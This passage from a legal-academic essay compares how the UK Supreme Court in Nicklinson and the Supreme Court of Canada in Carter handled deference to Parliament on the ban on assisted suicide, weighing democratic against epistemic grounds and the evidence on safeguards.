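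These examples are a good answer to anyone who doubts that judges can handle moral questions, but a weaker answer to the democratic argument. In *Bland*, Lord Mustill thought that citizens should settle the matter through their representatives. He decided it only because the case could not wait and no statute dealt with it, whereas section 2 deals with assisted suicide.

Lord Neuberger also thought that judges can sometimes take a difficult or unpopular decision on a moral question more easily than legislators, because they are relatively free from "pressures of the moment" and so more detached. He quoted a warning from Lord Brown, a former colleague, that majorities sometimes misuse their power, not least over what they see as moral issues. This epistemic argument favours the court, but its force depends on what is distorting the legislature's judgment. If members of parliament are afraid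 to help an unpopular minority, a detached judge may well see the minority's claim more clearly. It is less clear that fear or prejudice explained the ban on assisted suicide. In a later case, *Conway, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State for Justice*, the government's lawyer told the High Court that the government gives members a free vote on the subject, so they do not have to follow party orders. A judge can also be detached without knowing how to weigh Lamb's suffering against the safety of other people who are old, ill or disabled. Lord Neuberger did not push the point far, and accepted that democratic accountability gives the legislature the final say.

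The government also relied on Lord Bingham's remark in the *Countryside Alliance* case (2007), in which hunters challenged the Hunting Act 2004, that it would subvert the democratic process if opponents of the Act could "achieve through the courts what they could not achieve in Parliament". This reason is purely democratic, because it applies whether or not the hunting ban was wise. Lord Neuberger took it as a warning to be very cautious, but not as a reason to refuse to rule. Lord Bingham had also said that the respect due to an assembly varies with the subject, and the ban on assisted suicide intruded on Lamb's life far more than the hunting ban did on any hunter's. The remark also applies less easily to a declaration of incompatibility, because campaigners who win one still have to persuade Parliament to change the law.

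Lord Neuberger nevertheless thought that a declaration would be premature, for four reasons that he found convincing together:

- The question was difficult and sensitive, with moral and religious dimensions. This is mainly a democratic reason. He had already said that judges could cope with moral questions, so the controversy matters chiefly because it bears on who ought to settle them.
- It would take much thought to decide whether to change the law, and how. This is partly epistemic, because Parliament is better equipped to design a complicated scheme, but a court that makes a declaration does not have to design one.
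- Parliament was already considering the subject, and the House of Lords was about to debate a bill on assisted dying introduced by Lord Falconer. This reason is about timing, and belongs to neither ground.
- The Law Lords had told Parliament in 2001, in the British stage of the *Pretty* case, that the ban was justified, and two lower courts had since refused Nicklinson a declaration. Lord Neuberger did not want to reverse that message without warning. This is a reason of consistency and fairness between institutions, and again belongs to neither ground.

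The reason about timing soon lost its force. According to the Church Times, Parliament debated the bill in November 2014 and January 2015, but it fell when Parliament dissolved that March. The bill would not have helped Lamb anyway, because it covered only terminally ill people, though Lord Neuberger hoped that members would consider people like him as well. Lord Neuberger had warned that a new claim would have a real prospect of success if Parliament did not deal with the issue satisfactorily, but he had also said that a court might refuse a declaration even if Parliament left the law unchanged.

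### A court without the evidence

Lord Neuberger would have dismissed the appeal even without these reasons for waiting, because he thought the evidence was not ready. He wanted to be satisfied that there was a practical system for helping people like Lamb to die without endangering others. Lady Hale had raised one possibility during the hearing, in which a High Court judge would first check that the person's wish was "voluntary, clear, settled and informed". Lord Neuberger thought this would probably protect vulnerable people better than the existing practice, under which a prosecutor investigates after the person is dead. But the lower courts had mostly heard argument about whether a doctor could lawfully kill Nicklinson, and the government had not had a proper chance to respond to the proposal. The court also did not know whether Nitschke's machine was reliable, or whether the law could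 treat people in Lamb's position as a separate group.

These worries are about knowledge, but they do not amount to deference, because Lord Neuberger did not suggest that Parliament knew whether the machine worked or whether judges could detect pressure. He thought a court could find out, and he left room for a later case in which it might.

He did give Parliament an advantage by deciding who should lose if the facts remained uncertain. Lord Wilson, who agreed with him, put this most clearly. He said a court could not find the ban disproportionate unless it was satisfied that an exception would create only an "acceptably small" risk to people vulnerable to pressure. He thought the court might already be confident of this but could not be satisfied. Normally the government has to justify a limit on a right. Requiring the claimants to show that a safe exception is possible lightens that burden,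 which Chan lists as one way of deferring. Lord Wilson's reason was partly democratic, since he thought the community would expect "its unelected judiciary" to be extremely cautious here. He also listed eighteen matters that a judge might investigate before approving an assisted suicide, such as how long the person had wanted to die and who would benefit from the death.

Lord Mance was more critical of how the claimants had prepared their case. The trial judge in *Bedford* had a huge body of evidence, but in *Nicklinson* no court had heard expert witnesses on the risks of assisted suicide. The claimants' lawyers had told the Court of Appeal that assessing these risks would take a vast amount of detailed evidence. In the Supreme Court, they argued that the judges could rely on other inquiries, including a commission chaired by Lord Falconer, an expert panel of the Royal Society of Canada,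 and the trial in *Carter*, the Canadian case on assisted dying.

Lord Mance found weaknesses in all of these sources. Some prominent opponents of assisted dying had refused to give evidence to Lord Falconer's commission. Three of the people who wrote the Royal Society report were expert witnesses for the *Carter* claimants. The trial judge in *Carter*, Lynn Smith, had declined to rely on the report for contentious matters. She had not been convinced that an absolute ban protected people better than a ban with strict exceptions, but by 2014 an appeal court had overturned her decision. Lord Sumption added that she had excluded a good deal of apparently relevant material.

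The Canadian appeal court overturned Smith because it thought an older precedent had settled the question, so its decision is a poor reason to doubt her findings. Lord Mance had a better objection, which was that he did not think a British court could reliably assess risks and safeguards without examining first-hand evidence and hearing cross-examination. Like the Supreme Court of Canada in *Bedford*, he accepted that significantly different evidence can justify reopening an old ruling, but he thought that the claimants had not produced it and that sending the case back would amount to starting it again.

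### Lord Mance on competence and legitimacy

Lord Mance also explained how deference fits into the proportionality test. He thought it a mistake to apply the test without regard to "institutional competence and legitimacy". By using both words, he came closer than most judges to separating knowledge from authority. On competence, he thought judges can claim more expertise in some areas, such as personal liberty and access to justice, and legislators in others. On legitimacy, he observed that the legislature reflects the will of the majority while judges protect minorities and ensure equal treatment, so legitimacy can count in a court's favour as well as against it.

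He thought judges might be at least as well placed as Parliament to compare the interests at the final, balancing stage of the test. He did not assume that Parliament has the stronger claim wherever values are at stake.

In this case, however, Lord Mance would have given Parliament considerable weight. No safeguard would remove every risk, so someone had to decide how much risk was acceptable for the sake of people like Lamb. He thought Parliament's view deserved weight both on the value of the evidence and on the choice to make in light of it, even if the evidence looked weak to a court. These are separate claims, because the choice about acceptable risk is a value judgment, which the democratic ground supports leaving to elected members. But a court should not defer to Parliament's reading of weak evidence on epistemic grounds unless it has some reason to think Parliament reads such evidence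 better, and Lord Mance did not give one.

Lord Mance still refused to treat Parliament's decision as final. In the Belmarsh case, the government's lawyer had contrasted democratic institutions with the courts, and Lord Bingham had replied that the Human Rights Act gives judges a "very specific, wholly democratic, mandate". Lord Mance applied this reply to Lord Sumption's argument. An elected Parliament had asked the courts to review its statutes, so respect for Parliament is also a reason to review them. This answers the claim that judges should not rule on section 2 at all, but the Act leaves open how much weight they should give Parliament's view when they do.

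### Lord Sumption's three reasons

Lord Sumption made the fullest case for leaving the question to Parliament. He argued that the question involves a choice between moral values on which people disagree, that Parliament has already made that choice, and that the parliamentary process deals better with complicated facts.

He saw a conflict between the sanctity of life and personal autonomy. British society had reached no consensus on it, and he thought that anyone who decided the question would be strongly influenced by their personal view of assisted suicide. He considered this appropriate for elected representatives, but thought that judges who imposed their opinions would lack "all constitutional legitimacy". This is a clear example of the democratic ground for deference, because he did not claim that members of parliament have better moral judgment than judges.

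The argument is too broad if it covers every dispute about values. Parliament gave judges the task of weighing rights against other interests, and they often have to do it without a consensus to guide them. Lord Sumption accepted that delicate social questions are not always for Parliament alone. In *Re G* (2008), the Law Lords had rejected a rule that stopped unmarried couples from applying to adopt together. Lord Sumption explained the case by saying a court must decide where there is only one rational choice. But a law can be rational and still demand too much from the people it burdens, which is why the proportionality test has a final stage. Lord Mance understood Lord Sumption to be limiting judges to a test of rationality, and disagreed.

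Lord Sumption's description of the conflict also differs from the government's case, which defended section 2 as a way to protect vulnerable people. He noted that the lawyers had hardly discussed whether the ban could be justified as a protection of morals, though he did not rule that out. If the aim is to protect vulnerable people, the choice is no longer simply between the sanctity of life and autonomy. Lord Sumption himself said that the "real question" was how much risk to vulnerable people was acceptable so that others could have help to die. This is still a value judgment on which citizens may reasonably differ, but it depends much more on facts. If a safeguard almost eliminated the risk, many people who disagree about the sanctity of life could agree to allow assisted suicide.

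Lord Sumption's claim that Parliament had already chosen also rests on democratic authority. Parliament passed the ban in 1961 and kept it in 2009. Lord Joffe introduced bills to relax it in 2004 and 2005, and Lord Falconer tried to amend it in 2009, but all failed. Lord Sumption concluded that there had not been enough support in Parliament for a change and that the reasons were irrelevant. He again cited Lord Bingham's dictum from the hunting case.

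The parliamentary record gives him less support than he suggested. The attempts he listed took place in the House of Lords, whose members are unelected. Lord Bingham had asked for respect for what the House of Commons decided after an intense debate, but the Commons had approved the 2009 wording on assisted suicide after a brief debate in which ministers presented it as a clarification. The failed proposals also concerned the terminally ill, and Lord Joffe had said that he would not support a wider change. The Commons had therefore kept the ban without voting on whether to make an exception for people like Lamb. Members could have raised that question, so their silence carries some weight, though less than a vote would have.

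Lord Clarke agreed with Lord Sumption that judges should not impose their moral opinions. But he thought deference depended on Parliament having considered the question, and it had not yet considered people in Lamb's position. If Parliament chose not to debate their situation, he would expect a court to intervene. If it did debate it and kept the law after mature consideration, he would refuse a declaration, except perhaps in exceptional circumstances.

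Lords Reed and Hughes also relied mainly on the democratic ground. Lord Reed thought courts should normally respect the considered view of an institution that is representative and "democratically accountable". He also mentioned that courts and Parliament differ in expertise, but he did not claim that Parliament had the facts right. He left open a different result if social attitudes or Strasbourg's case law changed. Lord Hughes thought the constitution gives this decision to Parliament. He added, as a practical reason, that a change in the law would probably need a system of safeguards that no court can create.

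### Complex facts and "instinctive judgment"

Lord Sumption's remaining reason, that Parliament has a better process for dealing with complicated facts, at first seems epistemic. He gave three points in support. Parliament has access to more expert opinion and experience than a court can hear, it can take account of people who are not represented in the courtroom, and it can act on "an instinctive judgment about what the facts are likely to be" when the evidence is slight or inconclusive.

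His point about expertise is about knowledge, and House of Lords committees had gathered evidence on assisted suicide. But *Bedford* shows that a court can also build a large factual record if the parties ask it to. The claimants in *Nicklinson* had not asked, but that was a failure in how they ran their case and does not show that courts in general cannot investigate the subject.

His point about unrepresented people supports both grounds, since a decision-maker who hears from more of those affected will know more and treat them more fairly. The court had heard from some outside groups, including Care Not Killing, which opposes assisted dying, and Dignity and Choice in Dying, which supports it. This only partly solved the problem, because Lord Sumption was most worried about people who are less articulate and determined than Nicklinson, and such people seldom hire lawyers.

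Lord Sumption had good reason to think that evidence of pressure on patients would be hard to find. Doctors can test whether patients are mentally competent, but a competent patient may still ask to die because she feels that she is a burden. She may never say so, or may be wrong about what her family thinks. Lord Sumption expected this pressure to grow if assisted suicide became a normal choice. Several professional bodies, including the British Geriatrics Society, considered the risk high. He admitted that their evidence was anecdotal, but thought it unrealistic to expect decisive evidence either way.

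The claim about instinct applies to exactly this situation. Since it concerns facts, it might mean that Parliament's guesses are more likely to be right. Lord Sumption did not argue for this, and he offered no evidence that Parliament had guessed well in the past. He could have argued that members of parliament meet many constituents and come from varied backgrounds, so together they may have a fair idea of how families treat elderly relatives. But he also extended the claim to questions whose answers nobody can know, and on those nobody could show that Parliament's guess was better than a judge's.

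The claim makes more sense as a point about authority. When the facts remain uncertain, someone has to decide which mistake would be worse. Parliament might keep the ban when the risk is small, so that people like Lamb suffer needlessly, or relax it when the risk is large, so that some people die who did not really want to. Choosing between these dangers is a value judgment, even though the uncertainty is about facts. Elected members can make it because they have a mandate and voters can remove them. Geriatricians would probably have better instincts about elderly patients, but Lord Sumption is unlikely to have let a committee of them decide the criminal law.

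Lord Sumption came close to confirming this reading himself. He did not want to encourage the idea that a better-prepared case, with a full examination of safeguards, might have succeeded. Yet if Parliament's instinct mattered because it was probably accurate, good evidence from a trial ought to replace it. In his view, a court should not decide what procedures might reduce the risks, what risks would remain, or whether those risks are acceptable. Only the last is plainly a value judgment. Because he reserved all three questions for Parliament, his conclusion did not depend on the comparison of fact-finding abilities.

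A power to act on instinct also needs limits, because a government could otherwise defend almost any restriction on a right by predicting a harm that nobody can disprove. The power is easier to accept where good evidence is unavailable and mistakes could be fatal than where the government has not looked for evidence, as in the marriage-visa case *Quila*. Lord Sumption thought that good evidence was unavailable on assisted suicide, though in 2014 no British court had yet tried to gather it.

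### Two kinds of margin

Lord Sumption also argued that a British court should consider why Strasbourg had left a question to the United Kingdom. He distinguished two reasons.

One reason is that European countries hold different values, and the Convention allows more than one answer. His examples were Ireland's ban on abortion and crucifixes in Italian classrooms. He saw little scope for a country's own judges to hold that a rule breaches the Convention if the Strasbourg court has accepted it for this reason, unless values have fundamentally changed.

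The other reason is local knowledge, since whether a rule is necessary may depend on conditions that national institutions can assess better than an international court. A national institution must then make that assessment, even if Strasbourg has accepted the rule. Lord Sumption thought that both reasons applied to assisted suicide. The pressure on elderly people depends partly on conditions in Britain, but deciding how much risk to accept is a question of values.

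Strasbourg's lack of local knowledge gives it an epistemic reason to allow a country a margin. British judges live in the same country as members of parliament, so once they have heard evidence about British conditions, they have no such reason to defer to Parliament.

A margin based on diverse values also does not show that Parliament should choose. Lord Sumption accepted that the Convention does not determine which British institution uses the margin. He could conclude that British courts have little left to decide only by also assuming that a rule which satisfies Strasbourg cannot breach Convention rights under British law. Public Law for Everyone's *The right to die* (2014) discusses a similar argument by Mr Justice Sales in a 2012 case. He reasoned that the Human Rights Act protects Convention rights only as they have effect for the United Kingdom, so anything within the country's margin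 must be lawful.

Lord Neuberger rejected this assumption. He followed *Re G*, in which Lord Hoffmann had held that the UK's constitution determines how its institutions divide the margin, and that the margin does not pass automatically to the legislature. Lord Neuberger agreed that judges should respect Strasbourg's reasons, but thought the Human Rights Act ultimately requires them to form their own view.

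### Lady Hale and Lord Kerr

Lady Hale accepted that the risk of pressure justified a general ban on assisting suicide, but objected that section 2 allowed no exceptions. Ms B could choose to die because she needed a ventilator, while Lamb, who could breathe without one, could not. She thought the law could identify the few people who should have help by requiring them to have the mental capacity to decide, to have decided freely, to know their situation and options, and to be physically unable to act alone. She added that judges in medical treatment cases already made decisions that were just as hard.

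Lady Hale considered this a question "of principle rather than evidence". But the principle depends on an untested prediction that such a procedure would protect everyone else. Lord Sumption thought that hidden social pressure might influence what patients told a judge just as much as what they told a doctor. Lady Hale could reply that the government has to justify interfering with a right, so doubts should count against the ban. She noted that the government's claims about vulnerable people also lacked solid evidence. Much of her disagreement with Lord Wilson is therefore about who should bear the burden of proof.

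Lord Kerr went further and denied that the ban was rationally connected to its aim. He assumed that most of the vulnerable people it protects can end their own lives, and saw no reason why they would feel more pressure if the law allowed assistance only for people who cannot. Lord Neuberger answered convincingly that people as disabled as Lamb who want to go on living may be particularly vulnerable, and that an exception for Lamb would apply to them too.

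Lord Kerr rejected both grounds for deference. He thought a court should decline to make a declaration if it lacks the evidence or expertise to decide. But if it has enough material, it should not hold back merely because Parliament could investigate more fully. He considered past parliamentary debates irrelevant except as evidence that judges could evaluate for themselves. He accepted that courts should examine a law less strictly when its benefits are hard to prove, but his reason was the difficulty of proof, not that Parliament was a better judge.

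He and Lady Hale thought the democratic objection rested on a misunderstanding of what a declaration does. Parliament would remain free to do nothing, either because it disagreed with the court or because it preferred an incompatible law to any alternative. Lady Hale therefore said she was giving a professional opinion about legal rights, as the Human Rights Act required, rather than imposing her personal opinions. *The Blanket Ban on Assisted Suicide* (Draghici, 2015) similarly argues that the majority treated a declaration as an intrusion on the legislature, a view that the division of power under the Act does not convincingly support.

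This is a strong reply to Lord Sumption, who wrote as though judges would be making the choice themselves, but it does not entirely defeat the democratic argument for deference. Lord Neuberger warned against using words like "dialogue" to play down the seriousness of a declaration, and a court can reasonably want to be more confident before issuing one on a subject that divides the country. This caution justifies giving weight to Parliament's view when judging the law, but it falls well short of justifying a refusal to judge it.

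### Strasbourg's decision in 2015

Jane Nicklinson and Paul Lamb then applied to the European Court of Human Rights. According to Law & Religion UK's *Complaint of UK ban on assisted suicide held inadmissible* (2015), she complained that the British courts had failed to determine whether the ban was compatible with her and her husband's right to private life. Lamb complained that he had no opportunity to ask a court to let a volunteer end his life.

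The European Court of Human Rights, in *Nicklinson and Lamb v United Kingdom* (2015), rejected both applications as inadmissible. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2015), it found that Article 8 does not oblige national courts to examine the merits of a challenge to primary legislation, such as an Act of Parliament. States are generally free to decide which branch of government makes the choices that fall within their margin of appreciation. In the earlier case of *Koch v Germany*, the court had found a violation because German judges refused to consider a widower's complaint, but he was challenging a government agency's refusal to supply a lethal drug rather than legislation. In any event, the court thought most of the Supreme Court justices had dealt with the substance of Jane Nicklinson's claim. They had given Parliament's views great weight, as they were entitled to do.

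Lamb's application failed for a procedural reason. EachOther, a human rights website, explains that he had not argued in the Supreme Court for a judicial procedure to authorise voluntary euthanasia. The Strasbourg court would not rule on that argument before the British courts had had a chance to.

The decision permits British judges to defer to Parliament but does not require them to. The Strasbourg court left the division of work between Parliament and the courts to the British constitution, and on that reasoning it would not have objected if the Supreme Court had made the declaration Lady Hale wanted. It did not say that Parliament knew more about the risks, or that moral questions belong to elected bodies.

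## Carter: assisted dying in the Supreme Court of Canada

Sue Rodriguez had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that paralyses the body and leaves the mind intact. She expected to live between two and fourteen months. She wanted a doctor to set up equipment that she could use to end her life when she chose, but Canada's Criminal Code made helping a suicide a crime punishable by up to fourteen years in prison. In *Rodriguez* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by five to four. John Major, one of the majority judges, later called it "a haunting type of case", as quoted in *Carter v. Canada* (Butler and Tiedemann, 2015), a background paper for Canadian legislators. Rodriguez died in 1994 with the help of an anonymous doctor.

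The majority agreed that the ban limited Rodriguez's security of the person, but held that it did so in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice. They relied on three claims about the situation in 1993: that people widely accepted a moral difference between letting a patient die and actively ending her life, that no halfway measure could protect vulnerable people, and that Western countries largely agreed that only a complete ban would prevent a slide into abuse. Claims like these can stop being true, or new evidence can show that they were wrong all along.

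### Why the trial judge could depart from *Rodriguez*

Gloria Taylor learned in 2009 that she had ALS, and challenged the same ban. Lee Carter and Hollis Johnson joined her. Carter's mother, Kay, had a painful spinal condition, and they had helped her travel to a Swiss clinic to die, knowing they might face prosecution. Justice Lynn Smith of the Supreme Court of British Columbia heard the case in late 2011 and ruled for the claimants in June 2012.

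Smith was a trial judge, so she had to follow *Rodriguez* on the points it had decided, but she found gaps in it. The 1993 majority had not considered the right to life. Smith thought the ban limited that right because it could push someone like Taylor to kill herself early, while she was still physically able to. The majority also had not asked whether the ban was overbroad or grossly disproportionate, because courts had not yet recognised those tests. The British Columbia Court of Appeal overturned her ruling by two votes to one and held that only the Supreme Court of Canada could reconsider *Rodriguez*.

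In *Carter v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2015), all nine judges of the Supreme Court agreed with Smith. Only Chief Justice McLachlin had also sat in the 1993 case, in which she dissented. The court applied the rule from *Bedford* on reopening settled questions and found both a new legal issue and a fundamental change in the evidence. The law on overbreadth had developed, and the trial record contained evidence that could undermine all three of the 1993 majority's claims if a judge accepted it.

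The change in the law is easier to see than the change in the facts. The Attorney General of Canada's *Respondent's Factum*, the government's written argument, pointed out that the vast majority of Western democracies still banned assisted suicide, and that at least 24 American state legislatures had rejected bills to allow it in the previous two decades. Western opinion had not reversed, but several places had now tried a halfway measure for years, and researchers had studied the results. The judges had much less evidence in 1993, when they decided that no such measure would work.

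### What the trial judge found

The claimants filed more than 70 sworn statements, the governments had seven weeks to respond, and the lawyers cross-examined several of the experts, some in front of Smith. Her judgment, the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Carter v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2012), covers assisted dying in Oregon, Washington, Montana, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Colombia. Researchers had studied Oregon, the Netherlands and Belgium most. In Oregon, doctors could prescribe a lethal drug only to adults they expected to die within six months. Dutch and Belgian doctors could also administer the drug themselves, and their patients did not have to be terminally ill.

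Smith first asked whether doctors in these places followed the rules. In the Netherlands, they reported 80 per cent of euthanasia cases in 2005, compared with 18 per cent in 1990. The number of patients whose lives Dutch doctors ended without an explicit request fell from about 1,000 to 550 a year over the same period. In Belgium, doctors reported only about 53 per cent of presumed cases in 2007. Deaths without an explicit request were less common there than in 1998, but the government argued that most of the fall came before legalisation. Smith thought the Oregon process worked fairly well, though its data depended largely on doctors' reports of their own conduct.

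She then considered the evidence on vulnerable people. The main study, by the philosopher Margaret Battin and colleagues, compared rates of assisted death in vulnerable groups with those in the wider population in Oregon and the Netherlands. They found no higher rate among people who were elderly, poor, uninsured, disabled or psychiatrically ill, or among women or ethnic minorities. Only people with AIDS had a higher rate, and those data came from before modern treatment.

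Ilora Finlay, a British palliative care doctor and member of the House of Lords who testified for the government, had joined a colleague in criticising the study. They objected that it counted people as elderly only from the age of 85, whereas 68 per cent of those who had died under the Oregon law were 65 or older. They also thought it measured the wrong things, because a wealthy, educated patient may still be vulnerable if she is in despair or feels she is a burden to her family.

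Smith held that the study's findings about social groups withstood this criticism, but accepted that it could show nothing about despair or family pressure. Her evidence on those was weaker. Another Oregon study suggested that up to three patients might have obtained lethal drugs while depression impaired their judgment. She admitted that statistics could not show whether family pressure had occurred, or how often. But researchers who had studied how patients reached their decisions reported that relatives usually tried to talk them out of assisted dying, and she concluded that pressure was neither widespread nor easy to hide.

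This is the danger that most worried Lord Sumption in *Nicklinson*. Smith's evidence reduces the worry but does not remove it, because a patient who hides her reasons from her doctor may also hide them from a researcher.

Smith was also careful about applying foreign experience to Canada. Dutch and Belgian doctors had helped patients die before the law allowed it, while almost all Canadian doctors had obeyed the ban, so she did not think rule-breaking in those countries predicted much about Canada. Oregon was a better guide, but she thought that even from its experience "only a weak inference can be drawn".

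Smith's confidence in safeguards therefore relied heavily on Canadian medical practice. Doctors already had to decide whether a patient who refused life-saving treatment was competent, informed and free from pressure. She found that they could do the same for a patient who asked for help to die, and concluded that strict and well-enforced limits could "very substantially" minimise the risks.

The trial judge heard from ethicists as well as doctors, and found that most of the ethical evidence supported the view that assisted death is morally no different from accepted practices that very probably lead to death. This treats moral opinion as something a court can learn from experts, which is doubtful. Moral philosophers may notice bad arguments that other people miss, but the government's lawyers described ethicists as firmly divided, and a majority of ethicists has no authority to settle the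 question for everyone else. The Supreme Court of Canada mentioned the finding but did not need it to decide that the ban was unjustified.

### A narrow aim

In the Supreme Court, the government argued that the ban aimed both to protect vulnerable people and to preserve life. The Court accepted only the first aim, holding that the ban existed to protect vulnerable people "from being induced to commit suicide at a time of weakness".

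The choice between these aims largely decided what the rest of the case was about. Suppose that Taylor makes a free and informed decision to die, and a doctor helps her. If the aim is to preserve life, her death is what Parliament wanted to prevent, and better safeguards cannot help, because they would only confirm that she meant it. If the aim is to protect people from being induced to die in a moment of weakness, the only reason to stop her is that doctors might confuse her with someone under pressure. People who disagree about the value of life can still look at the same evidence on how often doctors make that mistake.

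The narrow aim also made it easy to show a breach of section 7 of the Charter. The government had conceded at trial that not everyone who wants to commit suicide is vulnerable, and Smith had found that Taylor was not vulnerable. The ban therefore limited some people's rights for no reason connected with its aim, which made it overbroad. The Court needed no evidence from Oregon or Belgium to conclude this. The government replied that anyone might be vulnerable and that vulnerable people are hard to identify, but the Court treated this as a possible justification under section 1, as it had treated the similar argument about pimps in *Bedford*.

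The Court gave three reasons for defining the aim narrowly. First, the majority in *Rodriguez* had named the protection of vulnerable people as the purpose of the ban, and mentioned the preservation of life only as a value behind it. Second, an aim as broad as preserving life would make it hard to call any ban overbroad, so the result would be "foreordained". Third, the ban was not even directed at preventing suicide, since attempting suicide was no longer a crime.

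The second reason counts equally against the narrow aim. Once the Court had adopted that aim and the government had made its concession, a finding of overbreadth was almost certain. The third reason is not convincing either. As the Attorney General of Canada pointed out, Parliament stopped punishing attempted suicide in 1972 because it wanted to care for suicidal people, not because it thought they had a right to die. A better argument for the narrow aim is that Canadian law already let competent patients refuse food, water and life support, so it did not preserve life in all circumstances. Even so, many people see a moral difference between allowing a patient to refuse treatment and allowing a doctor to kill her. If Parliament shared their view, it could have wanted the ban partly for that reason.

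### How much deference Parliament was owed

When the Court asked whether the government could justify the ban under section 1, it first said that courts must give the legislature "a measure of deference" at this stage. Assisted dying involved complex issues of social policy and several competing values, and Parliament had to weigh the interests of people who might be at risk against those of people who wanted help to die. The Court concluded that it owed Parliament's choice "a high degree of deference".

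The Court then reduced the degree of deference it owed Parliament. In an earlier case, about a religious community that objected to photographs on driving licences, it had suggested that a "complex regulatory response" to a social problem deserves particular deference. Smith had found that an absolute ban was not such a response, and the Supreme Court agreed.

These two steps involve different grounds for deference. Conflicting values are mainly a democratic reason to defer, while the complexity of a regulatory scheme is mainly an epistemic one, because a legislature that has designed a detailed system of permits and inspections probably knows things about it that a court does not. A flat ban requires much less of that knowledge, so the Court was right to give less weight to Parliament's expertise. But a simple law can be just as democratic as a complicated one. For example, nobody thinks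 a parliament's choice to abolish the death penalty without exceptions deserves less respect because the statute is short.

The Court could have answered that a total ban gives nothing to people like Taylor, so it is weaker evidence that Parliament weighed their interests. That would be a good reason to look at what Parliament had done, and the record was stronger than the British one. According to the Attorney General of Canada, members of parliament introduced nine bills to relax the law between 1991 and the trial, and debated six of them. In April 2010 the House of Commons rejected a scheme like the one the claimants wanted, by 228 to 59 in a free vote. A Senate committee had held thirty days of hearings in the 1990s, and most of its members recommended keeping the ban on assisting suicide. Canada's elected members, unlike Britain's, had considered and decided the question, but the Supreme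 Court did not mention their vote when it decided how much deference to give.

### Minimal impairment and the evidence from Belgium

To pass the necessity stage of the proportionality test, which Canadian courts call "minimal impairment", the government had to show that no less drastic measure would achieve its aim "in a real and substantial manner". Smith had said she would have accepted that only an absolute ban would do if doctors could not reliably judge whether patients were competent and acting freely, or if experience abroad showed abuse, carelessness or a slide towards the casual ending of lives, but she found none of this.

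The government objected that Smith herself had called some of the evidence weak and had noted failures to follow the rules in other countries. The Supreme Court applied the standard it had set in *Bedford* for findings about society, and held that pointing to conflicting evidence did not prove a clear error.

The government also brought new evidence, a sworn statement by Etienne Montero, a Belgian professor of bioethics. He described recent Belgian cases of euthanasia involving minors and people with psychiatric disorders or minor medical conditions. He argued that once a country allows euthanasia, "it becomes very difficult to maintain a strict interpretation" of the legal conditions.

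The Court was not persuaded, for two reasons. Belgium had legalised a practice that was already common among its doctors, and Canada had no such history. The cases also came from an oversight body that had discretion to interpret the Belgian rules, and the Belgian parliament had chosen not to restrict that discretion. The Court thought the cases gave little insight into how a Canadian system would work, and added that such cases would fall outside the limits it was setting.

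The argument about Belgian medical culture is a fair answer to fears that doctors will break the rules, but a weaker one to Montero's main point, that the rules themselves would loosen. That could happen even in a country with no history of secret euthanasia. Once the law allows assisted death for one group because they are suffering, other people who suffer as much can ask why it excludes them.

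The government's last argument was that Smith's proposed system "accepts too much risk". The Court answered that this argument would force claimants to prove that safeguards could remove every danger, when section 1 places the burden on the government. It said that justification requires "demonstration, not intuition", and that a speculative fear could not support an absolute ban.

That is a good answer if the government is only guessing. But Smith had found that safeguards could greatly reduce the risk, not that they could remove it, so the Court still had to make a value judgment about the remaining danger. It made that judgment while discussing necessity. Because it found that the ban failed at that stage, it did not go on to the final stage, where it would have had to compare benefits and harms openly.

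The Court did offer an argument for accepting the risk. A patient who asks doctors to turn off her ventilator may also be depressed, or under pressure from her family, and Canadian law trusts doctors to assess her individually. The Court saw no logical reason to think such patients less vulnerable than those who ask for more active help. The judges could therefore rely on a level of risk that Canadians already accept instead of inventing their own standard. The argument's weakness is that far more people could ask for help to die than depend on machines, so the same error rate could lead to more wrongful deaths.

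### Why London and Ottawa reached different results

Seven months before *Carter*, the judges in *Nicklinson* considered the same ban, with the same aim of protecting vulnerable people, and had access to much of the same foreign evidence. Seven of the nine refused a declaration. The narrow aim cannot explain why the two courts reached different results, because the parties in *Nicklinson* had agreed on it too.

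The trial explains part of the difference. Lord Mance, who doubted Smith's findings, would not assess the risks without first-hand evidence and cross-examination. Smith had both, and used them to judge the experts as well as their studies. She thought one psychiatrist's passionate opposition to assisted suicide cast some doubt on his impartiality. She took it as a sign of objectivity that Linda Ganzini, a leading researcher on assisted dying in Oregon, had changed her mind about how doctors should handle requests from patients who might be depressed.

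The burden of proof explains more. Lord Wilson had in effect placed it on the claimants, while the Canadian government had to satisfy the Court that no measure less strict than a total ban would work. When the evidence is good but incomplete, as Smith's was, the side with the burden of proof will often lose.

The courts also disagreed about what Parliament may do without proof. Lord Sumption thought it could act on an instinctive judgment about the facts, but the Canadian judges ruled out intuition as a justification. His point seems to have been about authority, and if so, Smith's evidence does not refute it. The evidence does show that he was too pessimistic about what a trial could find out.

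The Canadian court deferred less than the British court, even though it had more power to override its legislature. Its ruling would remove the ban on assisted dying for a whole class of patients, which a British declaration could not do.

### Did the Court avoid the moral question?

In *Fundamental Rights, Physician-Assisted Death and the Court's Institutional Role*, the law professor Leckey compares the two rulings and is uneasy about the Canadian method. The British judges had argued about whether a court must describe a workable alternative before it finds a law disproportionate. Lord Neuberger thought the court should at least have some idea of one, and Lord Kerr denied that it had to set out a complete scheme. The Canadian judges largely avoided this problem by deferring to Smith's finding that a safe system was possible. Leckey suggests that this "technocratic focus" on her findings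 arguably let the Court "minimize its moral engagement".

The best reply is that the Court had already taken a moral position before it reached the safeguards. When it decided that the ban limited liberty and security of the person, it called a person's response to a grievous and irremediable illness critical to her dignity and autonomy. It acknowledged the sanctity of life but held that section 7 also respects the role of autonomy and dignity at the end of life. It then refused to accept speculative fears as grounds for keeping the ban, which was a moral choice about whether patients like Taylor should suffer for the sake of caution. After taking these positions, it had good reason to leave the effectiveness of safeguards to the judge who had heard the witnesses.

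This only partly answers the charge that the Court used facts to avoid the moral question. Leckey's criticism is strongest on two points. The Court explained why autonomy matters but did not fully explain why it should outweigh the remaining danger to other people. It also excluded the preservation of life when it defined the law's aim, so it never had to weigh that goal directly against Taylor's claim.

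### Parliament's response and the present law

The Court declared the ban void for a competent adult who clearly consents to die and has a "grievous and irremediable medical condition" that causes enduring and intolerable suffering. This went further than Smith's order, which covered only patients in an advanced state of decline and excluded anyone who was clinically depressed. The Court suspended its ruling for a year because it thought Parliament better able than judges to create complex regulatory systems. It also noted that the ruling did not force doctors to take part.

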